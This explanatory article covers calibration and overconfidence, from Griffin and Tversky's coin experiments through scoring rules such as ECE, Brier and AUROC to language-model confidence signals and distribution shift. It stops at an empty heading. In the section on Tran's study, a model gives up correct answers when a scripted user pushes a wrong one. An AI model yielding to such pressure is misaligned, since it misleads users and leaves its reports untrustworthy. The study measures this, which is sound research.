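# Overconfidence under Weak or Shifted Evidence, and How Counterfactual Challenge Sets Test for It

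## What do calibration, weak evidence and shifted evidence mean?

A predictor, such as a weather forecaster, doctor, image classifier or language model, answers questions and attaches a probability to each answer. That probability is its confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right, and overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Psychologists documented overconfidence in people long before anyone measured it in machines. Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992, reprinted 2002), list physicians, lawyers, engineers and security analysts among the professions that show it. They name weather forecasters as an exception, since forecasters get immediate feedback and forecast rain realistically.

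Much of the current research on language models concerns the narrower problem of whether a model's confidence falls as it should when evidence is sparse, comes from an unreliable source, or differs from what the model learned from. A counterfactual challenge set tests this by changing the evidence in known ways and checking whether confidence changes with it.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A predictor is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c that it uses,

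P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It is overconfident at level c when the fraction of correct answers among those given with confidence c is less than c, and overconfident overall when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy.

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force that includes a draft of the paper with Griffin, describes two groups of students whose confidence did not match their accuracy. In the first, 111 undergraduates stated probabilities for twelve events that would be settled within two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. They were overconfident, with average confidence of 77% and accuracy of 62%. Barely 60% of the statements they rated between 70% and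 80% likely came true. In the second, a comparable group of 60 students predicted which side they would take in a poll on social and political questions, then answered the poll a couple of months later. They were underconfident, with average confidence of 81% and accuracy of 87%. Both groups used the same response scale, so misuse of the scale cannot explain both results.

Calibration describes a predictor's answers over a population of cases, so it can't be judged from a single answer. A calibrated predictor should be wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Even ten such answers don't show much, because a predictor whose true rate is 80% will get six or fewer of them right about one time in eight. Calibration can also change when the population does. Suppose a predictor gives 75% confidence to every answer, and half of its questions come with ample evidence and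 half with very little. If it is right 90% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole test but overconfident by 15 points on the questions with little evidence. An ordinary test that reports only the average would miss this.

The same imaginary predictor is also equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so a user cannot tell which ones to doubt. Tversky (1992), in the final report on the same grant, also called *Decision Under Conflict*, separates calibration from what he calls resolution, the ability to distinguish events that occur from events that do not. Machine-learning researchers usually call this ability discrimination.

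### Three ways to obtain a language model's confidence

Researchers usually measure people's confidence by asking them how confident they are. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state the probability that their choice was correct. The researchers suspected that people overrate their answers because they look mainly for evidence that supports their choice. A language model can be asked for its confidence in the same way, and there are also two other methods that would hardly work on a person.

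Take a question with two options, A and B, to which the model answers B.

- **Stated confidence** is the number or phrase that the model writes when the prompt asks for one, for instance "80%".
- **Token probability** comes from inside the model. Before it writes anything, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the researcher reads off the probability of "B".
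- **Agreement among samples** comes from repetition. The researcher lets the model answer the same question, say, twenty times with some randomness in its choice of words. If fourteen of the answers are B, the confidence is 70%.

Each way of measuring a model's confidence has a weakness. Stated confidence is text the model generates, so it may reflect how people write about certainty as much as the model's chance of being right. Token probability suits short labels, but in a free-form answer the probability is split among many wordings of the same claim. Agreement across repeated answers measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake in all twenty samples scores 100%.

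They can also respond differently to the same change in evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared all three while varying how reliable the evidence was. More reliable evidence significantly raised stated confidence and agreement among samples. But the token probabilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did not follow the strength of the evidence when it varied in specificity or source credibility. A finding that a model ignores weak evidence may therefore be true of only some kinds of confidence.

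Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found a still sharper split in open-weight models, whose internal values researchers can read directly. They gave the models information about a coin and obtained two predictions, the probability of heads as the next token and an estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. They then measured how closely each prediction followed the information. A slope of 1 means it followed fully, and 0 means not at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-token probability followed a written-out record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but a rate stated by a source with a slope of only 0.01. The estimates showed the opposite pattern in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, hardly following the record (0.02 to 0.32) but mostly following stated figures (generally 0.5 to 1.0). These are predictions about a coin, not confidence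 in an answer, but in both cases whether evidence appears to have had any effect can depend on how researchers take the reading.

### Strength and weight

Weak evidence is evidence that should move a careful reasoner only a little. Griffin and Tversky's distinction between strength and weight explains why people easily overrate it. The strength of evidence is how extreme it looks, and its weight is how much of it there is or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the credibility of the writer is weight. Griffin and Tversky hypothesized that people focus on strength and adjust too little for weight. If so, people should be overconfident after reading a glowing letter from someone who barely knows the candidate, and underconfident when a large amount of good data points only slightly toward a conclusion.

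To test this, they asked participants to imagine spinning a coin, which (unlike tossing) favours one side because of small imperfections in the rim. Participants knew that the bias was 3:2 but not whether it favoured heads or tails. Their task was to judge, given h heads and t tails, how confident they should be that the bias was towards heads.

If the coin favours heads, the chance of that particular sequence is 0.6^h × 0.4^t. If it favours tails, the chance is 0.4^h × 0.6^t. With both biases equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of heads are the ratio of the two:

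odds = (0.6 / 0.4)^(h − t) = 1.5^(h − t).

The odds that a coin has the heads bias depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1, or 77%. Nineteen heads in 33 spins leave a surplus of five, which gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88%, even though 19 out of 33 looks close to an even split. The 77% means that, of all such coins that land heads three times out of three, 77% have the heads bias.

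Taking logarithms, with n for the number of spins, separates the parts:

log odds = n × (h − t)/n × log 1.5.

The first term is the weight, the second is the strength, and the third reflects how far apart the two hypotheses are. Doubling the weight should have the same effect as doubling the strength.

In Tversky's 1990 draft, the participants were 16 Stanford students. Each saw twelve samples, all with a majority of heads, and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 for each sample. The student whose judgments came closest to the correct values would win $20. The table shows the median answers.

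| Warranted confidence | 3 spins | 5 spins | 9 spins | 17 spins | 33 spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% (2 heads) | 60% (3 heads) | 55% (5 heads) | 54.5% (9 heads) | – |
| 77% | 85% (3 heads) | 80% (4 heads) | 66.9% (6 heads) | 59.5% (10 heads) | – |
| 88% | – | 92.5% (5 heads) | 77% (7 heads) | 64.5% (11 heads) | 60% (19 heads) |

Every sample in a row deserves the same confidence, but the answers fall steadily from left to right as the samples grow and the proportion of heads gets less extreme. Three heads out of three drew an answer of 85%, while 19 out of 33 drew only 60%, even though the larger sample deserves more confidence. The answers are at most 8 points too high but as much as 28 points too low. The coin study shows most clearly that people misjudge how much confidence the evidence supports, which can make them underconfident as well as overconfident.

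Later work gives more support to the finding that people misjudge strength and weight than to the finding that they are overconfident. In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015) objected that the original participants had to imagine the spins and had no proper incentive to report what they believed. They rolled real ten-sided dice in front of 111 people in Durham, who then bet money at a range of odds, and inferred each person's probabilities from the bets. Strength still counted for more than weight. On a scale where both should have a coefficient of 1, strength had 0.74 and weight 0.44, compared with 0.81 and 0.31 in the 1992 study. But the average gap between samples that deserved equal confidence shrank from about 21 percentage points to 6. The excess confidence on small samples also disappeared once Antoniou and colleagues allowed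 for people's dislike of risk. Bets on a sample of five out of five then implied a belief of 70%, well under the warranted 88%. The same bets would have implied 93% if people were assumed to be indifferent to risk. The same behaviour can therefore count as overconfident or underconfident depending on how the experimenter turns it into a probability, and this difficulty also arises with language models.

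Other authors use "strength" to mean the total force of the evidence, strength and weight combined. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) use it this way in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones in abstract experiments, sports betting and financial markets. Their weak signals are close to what "weak evidence" means here, but their pattern does not match the table exactly, because nine heads in 17 is a weak signal and the students inferred too little from it.

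Log odds can also measure how far evidence moves a belief. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the deciban, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. After sixteen pieces of scientific evidence, belief in the true outcome had risen by an average of 4.37 decibans in Qwen3 (with its reasoning mode off) and 1.39 in Claude Opus 5. In the coin problem, each surplus head should shift belief by 1.76 decibans, so three heads in a row should move a careful reasoner further than the sixteen pieces of evidence moved even the most responsive model. A small movement need not be a mistake, since a model that already knows a finding has less to learn from reading about it.

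Two predictions can also be identical when the evidence behind them differs in weight. Suppose a coin's rate of heads could be anything, with every rate equally likely at the start. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but one more head raises the first figure to 60% and the second only to about 51%. A test that asked each question once would miss this difference. Li and colleagues define the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth. They measure it by adding the same new tosses to different starting points and seeing how far the prediction shifts. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses are worth 64 new observations. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, they were worth 20 to 53 when the model saw the full record and 9 to 151 when it saw a summary of the counts. The largest models came no closer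 to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either format.

### Weak evidence and shifted evidence

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor was trained or calibrated on and the data it now receives. It often occurs alongside weak evidence, but the two are separate problems. Evidence is weak when it would leave even a perfectly informed reasoner unsure. Under distribution shift, the evidence may be plentiful and clear, and the problem is how the predictor has learned to interpret it.

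Suppose a classifier learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays. A badly underexposed image from that hospital is weak evidence, and even a radiologist would hesitate over it. A sharp image from another hospital's machine is shifted evidence. A radiologist can read it easily, but the link the classifier learned between patterns of grey and disease may no longer hold. An underexposed image from the second hospital is both weak and shifted evidence.

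The coin example can show the difference between weak and shifted evidence in numbers. A hypothetical reasoner who calculates flawlessly has only ever dealt with coins biased 3:2, and now receives coins from a new batch biased 11:9. Nineteen heads in 33 spins warranted 88% confidence that an old coin favored heads, but warrants only 73% for a new one. The reasoner still arrives at 88% and is overconfident by 15 points, without having misjudged the strength or weight of the evidence. Two heads in three spins of an old coin is weak evidence with no shift, and the reasoner's 60% is correct. The same result from a new coin is both weak and shifted, and 60% is too high because the right figure is 55%.

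Weak evidence is visible in the case at hand, where anyone can count three spins. A shift may leave hardly any trace there, so a predictor can read all the evidence in the case correctly and still miss it. Even announcing the shift may not be enough. In another experiment in Tversky's 1990 draft, 40 students learned how common each type of coin was before they saw ten spins. When heads-biased and tails-biased coins were equally common, seven heads warranted 84% confidence in a heads bias, and the median answer was 70%. When tails-biased coins were nine times as common, seven heads warranted only 36% confidence, and the median answer was 60%. The median fell by 10 points, but it should have fallen by 48.

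### Counterfactual items

An evidence state is a question together with the evidence shown with it. A counterfactual item changes one chosen feature of an existing evidence state, so that the right answer or the warranted confidence changes in a known way. For example, the question might be when a certain couple married.

*Original:* "The parish register, filled in on the day, gives the date as 4 May 1812."

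*Edited:* "A grandson's memoir, written seventy years later, gives the date as 4 May 1812."

Both versions have the same best answer and an equally exact date, but the evidence is weaker in the altered version, so confidence should be lower. How much lower is a matter of opinion, so this pair establishes only the direction of the change. A coin problem would also establish its size. A counterfactual challenge set is a collection of items altered in this way, usually paired with their originals. Evidence sensitivity is the degree to which confidence moves when a change in the evidence changes the chance of being right.

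One of the coin experiments worked in much this way, decades before anyone built such sets for language models. Tversky's draft describes 50 students who judged whether a coin that landed heads in nine of twelve spins belonged to a type that lands heads 60% of the time or to a rival type. Only the rival type changed between versions. When the rival was a fair coin, the result warranted 72% confidence in the 60% type, and the median answer was 75%. When the rival was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, the result warranted 99.8% confidence, but the median answer was 80%. The students look nearly right on the first version alone, but the second shows that their confidence barely responded to a change that should have made them almost certain.

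## How is calibration measured, and what does each measure miss?

Testing whether confidence falls as evidence weakens first requires a way to score confidence on an ordinary set of questions. Researchers use several scores, which can rank the same predictors in opposite orders. For example, suppose a predictor answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right.

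### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and draws one point per bin. The point's horizontal position is the average confidence in the bin, and its height is the share of answers that are right. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident predictor's points lie below it. The example has two points, one on the diagonal at 60% confidence and one 20 percentage points below it at 90%. The diagram shows at which confidence levels the predictor is overconfident or underconfident, but a point based on three answers looks the same as one based on three thousand unless the researcher also shows the number of answers in each bin.

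Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin b out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam reports root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. In the example, this is √(0.5 × 0.20² + 0.5 × 0²) ≈ 0.14. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so RMS error is never smaller than ECE over the same bins.

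Both numbers leave out the direction of the gap. A predictor that gave 50% confidence to answers that were right 70% of the time would have the same 20-point gap but would be underconfident. To tell whether an ECE of 0.10 reflects overconfidence, a researcher must also compare average confidence with accuracy, which are 75% and 65% in the example.

A perfect ECE is also easy to get. A predictor that gave 65% confidence to each of 100 answers and got 65 right would have an ECE of 0 but no discrimination, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

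### What bins do to the score

The two confidence levels in the example make natural bins. When a predictor uses many levels, the researcher has to choose the bins, and that choice can raise or lower ECE.

Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a predictor gives 50 answers with 60% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 35 right. It is underconfident by 20 points on the first group and overconfident by 20 points on the second. If each group has its own bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. If a single bin covers 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is 0.

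Narrow bins hold few answers, so the share that are right strays from the true rate by luck. These chance gaps don't cancel, because ECE takes their absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated predictor, the expected gap in a bin of n answers with true accuracy p is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If such a predictor answers 100 questions with confidence spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and the researcher uses ten bins of ten answers, its ECE will average about 0.10, the same as the overconfident predictor's score in the example. With 10,000 questions, it would average about 0.01. To interpret an ECE from a small test, the reader therefore needs to know what a calibrated predictor would score with the same bins and number of answers. With two groups of 50 answers, at 90% and 60% confidence, a calibrated predictor would average about 0.045. If it were right 90% of the time when 90% confident,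 it would get 35 or fewer of 50 such answers right in less than one test in ten thousand, so the overconfidence in the example is very unlikely to be due to luck.

ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose half of a predictor's answers have 49% confidence and are all correct, and the other half have 51% confidence and are all wrong. ECE is 0.51 if there is a bin edge at 50%, but 0 if a single bin runs from 45% to 55%.

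Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, did away with the edges. Their method takes each answer's error, which is the outcome y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence c, and spreads it over neighbouring confidence levels in the shape of a bell curve K of width σ. It then averages the curves and measures the area between the result and zero:

SmoothECE = ∫ |(1/N) Σ (y_i − c_i) K_σ(t, c_i)| dt.

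Errors in opposite directions cancel if they are close together compared with σ and remain if they are far apart. The researcher doesn't have to pick σ, because the method uses the one value at which the score equals σ. For the predictor that alternates between 49% and 51%, SmoothECE is about 0.06. Moving all its answers to 50% would lower this gradually to 0, whereas binned ECE can jump by 0.51 when a bin edge moves. For the predictor with two groups of 50, SmoothECE is 0.10, the same as ECE. Smoothing does not remove the effect of luck, because chance gaps still add to the area. The trick of always answering 65% also still gets a perfect score.

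### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over all 100 answers is 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 a predictor would get by giving every answer 50%.

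A predictor can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the predictor gives it confidence c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c = p. Only the first part is under the predictor's control at that point, since the second depends on how uncertain the answer is. Averaging over a whole test gives a similar split into three terms, where a_k is the accuracy of the answers with confidence c_k and a is the overall accuracy:

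Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

- **Reliability**, the first term, is the squared calibration gap. Despite its name, lower is better. It equals the square of the RMS calibration error, here 0.02.
- **Resolution**, the second, is how far the accuracy of the different groups departs from the overall accuracy. Higher is better, which is why the formula subtracts it. The example's groups are right 70% and 60% of the time, so resolution is only 0.05² = 0.0025.
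- **Uncertainty**, the third, depends only on the overall accuracy. For 65% it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

The original predictor's Brier score is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. The predictor that always gives 65% has zero reliability penalty and zero resolution, so it scores 0.2275. This is better (lower) because the original predictor's penalty for overconfidence (0.02) is eight times its credit for telling the two groups apart (0.0025).

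AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 700 of them and the two tie in 1,125, so AUROC is (700 + 562.5) / 2,275 = 0.555. The predictor that always gives 65% ties on every pair and scores 0.5, which is chance level.

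All four predictors in the table are right on 65 of 100 questions.

| Confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 70% in place of 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 55% on every right answer, 45% on every wrong one | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 1 |

Replacing 90% with 70% fixes the calibration without changing AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A developer can make this simple correction afterwards, but it has to hold on new questions too. Relabelling can't help the predictor that always gives 65%, because its confidence is the same for every answer and so doesn't show which ones are more likely to be wrong. The last predictor has by far the worst ECE in the table but is the most useful of the four, because anyone who notices the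 pattern can separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare across tests. A predictor that is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than anything in the table, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It therefore helps to compare a Brier score with a(1 − a), the score a predictor would get by giving its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence every time.

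In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash 99 trivia questions and then, in a separate prompt, asked it for the probability that its answer was true. It was right 90.9% of the time but gave an average probability of 77.6%. This self-evaluation had a Brier score of 0.132, worse than the 0.083 it would have scored by giving 91% for every answer. Yet its AUROC was 0.920, so the probabilities were too low but in nearly the right order. Agreement with three further samples from the same model had a much better Brier score (0.057) but a much worse AUROC (0.765), so which signal is better depends on the measure.

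### Scoring a model that may decline to answer

Another kind of test asks for no confidence at all. It lets the model decline to answer and takes points away for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built such a test at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, with hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no documents or search tools. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting scores are

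net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. It is easy to misread as the share of wrong answers among all answers, which can be far lower.

To maximize its expected net score, a model should answer whenever its probability p of being right exceeds 50%, since p − (1 − p) is then positive. The net score therefore tests confidence at only one threshold. The predictor with 90% and 60% confidence and the one that always gives 65% would both answer all 100 questions, so both would have a net score of 30 and a hallucination rate of 100%. The predictor that gives 55% to its right answers and 45% to its wrong ones would have a net score of 65 and a hallucination rate of 0%.

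One score can also improve while the other gets worse. If the predictor with two groups declined whenever its confidence was below 80%, it would give 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would improve from 100% to 15/65, or 23%, but its net score would fall from 30 to 20, because it would lose 30 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. The prompt does not state the penalty, so a model that declines at 60% confidence may be perfectly calibrated but apply a strict threshold for "confident".

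A different model led on each score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026, shortly before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which together imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of about 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

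Which of these models is most reliable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score makes this penalty equal to the reward for a right answer. If the penalty were less than about half the reward, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. If it were three times the reward, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

The hallucination rate can also rise steeply when a model makes few additional mistakes. On the earlier version of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. But accuracy had also risen, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the rate was calculated over fewer non-correct responses. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24%, and the net scores were level. A model can also get better at declining to answer without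 losing knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis noted no loss of accuracy.

A model that declines every question gets a net score of 0. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and a score of 0 would have put a model in fourth place out of 36. The current version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Since removing easy questions made the test harder, the rise in the best score from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the progress.

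### The choice of signal changes the verdict

All the measures that use confidence take it as given, but several signals from a language model could serve as its confidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, scored four of them on the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answered 200 trivia questions. A scripted user then told the model it was wrong and proposed a plausible wrong answer, and the model answered again. The comparison uses the 195 conversations in which the model stated a readable confidence both times.

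Answer likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The internal probe is a simple classifier that Tran trained to predict from the model's activations whether the model's first answer was right. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the label "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

| Signal | ECE, first answer | AUROC, first answer | ECE, second answer | AUROC, second answer |
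|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.564 | 0.375 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.852 | 0.203 | 0.862 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.230 | 0.852 | 0.411 | 0.630 |
| Internal probe | 0.118 | 0.848 | 0.260 | 0.649 |

Whether user pressure appeared to damage the model's calibration depended on the confidence measure. ECE nearly doubled when confidence was measured by answer likelihood, which suggests that it did. Calibration appeared to improve under stated confidence and showed no real change under P(True).

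Accuracy fell from 59% to 44% because the model replaced correct answers with the user's wrong one. Its answer likelihood rose by only 0.02 on average, so the gap between likelihood and accuracy widened. P(True) fell by 0.26 on average but by 0.85 on the answers that had switched from right to wrong, so it still separated right answers from wrong ones well.

The apparent improvement in the calibration of stated confidence is an artefact of ECE. Before the challenge, the model's average stated confidence was 28% and its accuracy was 59%. Afterwards they were 10% and 44%, so the model was slightly more underconfident than before. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but it can be larger if the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. ECE exceeded the gap by about 0.19 before the challenge and by only about 0.03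 after it, so the score improved largely because the model went from being overconfident at some levels to being underconfident at nearly all of them. AUROC did rise. Stated confidence was close to useless for picking out right answers before the challenge, but was better at it than answer likelihood afterwards.

The probe's scores also depend on which questions Tran tested it on. On its training questions, its AUROC was 1.000 and its ECE was at most 0.002. The values in the table come from questions left out of its training.

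These results cover one small model, one set of questions and one kind of message. Tran tested four other models and did not find the same pattern of rises and falls, though the signals still disagreed. The study is therefore good evidence that a calibration result for one signal does not carry over to another, but it provides little evidence about which signal to trust.

Even the wording of the request affects the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 fixed and asked for confidence again in two equivalent wordings, one direct and one asking for the probability of being wrong. Reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. For Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one wording and 0.909 with the other.

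### How many answers a verdict needs

Estimating how often a predictor is right at 80% confidence, to within 5 points either way, takes about 250 answers at that level. A reliability diagram with ten such points needs about 2,500. Many studies of language models have far fewer, and dividing a test by the quality of the evidence thins out each group further. (Counterfactual items paired with their originals call for other scores.)

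With 195 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would still have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. In Tran's table, the rise from 0.230 to 0.411 for answer likelihood is too large to be chance, but the fall from 0.220 to 0.203 for P(True) could easily be noise. Chance affects AA-Omniscience less because it has 3,000 questions. An accuracy of 68% there has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so a one-point lead is uncertain, but the differences in hallucination rate between the leading models are not.

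The precision of AUROC depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the total, and accurate models give few wrong answers. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors in the study by Meyer and colleagues, so each error accounts for a ninth of its AUROC. Moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.11, three times the difference between the AUROCs of stated confidence (0.956) and self-evaluation (0.920). Averaging stated confidence with agreement among samples raised AUROC to 0.973, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.03 to +0.09, so Meyer and colleagues don't claim that the average is better.

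Errors in the answer key distort measured calibration as much as a small sample does, and they make models look overconfident because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. For example, the trivia set's key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one was on a disputed question, which they dropped. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 12, three were correct and one was on a disputed question. These corrections removed about a third of the apparent errors and made calibration look substantially better. The researchers did not check the answers marked right, so their audit could only make the models look more accurate.

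## Why does confidence stay high when the data change?

A predictor can lose its calibration without changing at all. Take one that gives 80% confidence to every answer. Three quarters of its questions are easy, and it gets 90% of those right. The rest are hard, and it gets 50% of those right. Its accuracy is

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%,

so it is perfectly calibrated. If the mixture reverses and three quarters of the questions are hard, its accuracy becomes

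0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%.

The predictor handles each kind of question as well as before, but its confidence is still 80%, so it is overconfident by 20 points.

A second predictor gives the same answers, with 90% confidence on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. When the mixture reverses, its average confidence falls from 80% to 60% along with its accuracy, so it stays calibrated. Both predictors have an ECE of 0 on the original questions, so ECE can't be used there to tell which one will stay calibrated. Their Brier scores on those questions do differ, at 0.16 for the first and 0.13 for the second.

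The second predictor stays calibrated only if the relation between question and answer stays the same, so that a hard question still has a 50% chance of a right answer. Statisticians call it covariate shift when only the frequency of different inputs changes. The predictor's confidence must also distinguish between the kinds of question whose shares change. Suppose half of the hard questions were about history, and the predictor got 80% of those right, while the other half were about chemistry, and it got 20% right. If every hard question were now about chemistry, the predictor would be overconfident on hard questions by 30 points.

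### When the base rate changes

The relation between question and answer often changes even when each question looks the same as before. Suppose a fact-checker finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up for a true claim as for a false one. If half of all claims are true, the fact-checker should be 75% confident that this one is true. If only one claim in ten is true, the same evidence gives odds of 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so the fact-checker should be only 25% confident.

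Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured this effect in language models. They computed how probable a model finds a claim after a prompt that describes factual statements, and how probable it finds the same claim after a prompt that describes non-factual ones. The difference between the two log probabilities, E, serves as the evidence. The confidence that the claim is true is then

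confidence = σ(E + log(π / (1 − π))),

where π is the share of claims that are true and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log odds back into a probability. The test used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages and open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

With equal numbers of true and false claims, ECE was about 0.1. Srey and colleagues then varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% while keeping the formula's value for that share at 50%, and ECE rose to 0.4 at the extreme. Using the real share in the formula lowered ECE to as little as 0.04 without retraining. AUROC stayed the same because the correction adds the same amount to the log odds of every claim.

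Scores that stay near 50% when the share of true claims changes could explain an ECE of about 0.4. On balanced claims, the method's Brier score was 0.2405, close to the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would get, which suggests that many of its scores lie near 50%. If they stay there when only 10% of the claims are true, they will be about 40 points too high, and the ECE will be the same as when 90% are true and the scores are about 40 points too low.

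The correction depends on knowing the base rate, which the researchers had set. Someone checking claims from a new website usually has to guess it. Even people who know the base rate may underuse it, as Tversky's students did.

### Cues that stop being informative

A cue can also lose its connection to the answer. Consider again a classifier that looks for pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital, where half of the patients in the sample have the disease. It uses two cues. The pattern in the lungs points to the right answer 75% of the time. A mark in the corner of the image, which this hospital happens to put mostly on scans of very sick patients, points to it 90% of the time. If the two cues err independently, the classifier should multiply their odds:

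- When the cues agree, the odds are 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, so confidence is 96%.
- When they disagree, the classifier should follow the mark with odds of 9 to 3, so confidence is 75%.

At the first hospital, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and its average confidence is 90%. At a second hospital, the mark is unrelated to disease. The cues now agree in half of the cases, and the answer they share is right in 75% of those. When they disagree, the classifier follows the mark and is right 25% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but its average confidence falls only to 86%.

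Better discrimination at the first hospital would not have prevented this, since the classifier already made the best possible use of both cues there.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, created a comparable situation with 37 million records of online advertisements. A neural network used 13 numbers and 26 categories to predict whether a user would click. The researchers replaced a share of the category values with random ones, as a crude imitation of categories that appear and disappear over time. As that share rose, the network's Brier score and its ranking of ads by likelihood of a click both got worse.

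### Training that keeps raising confidence

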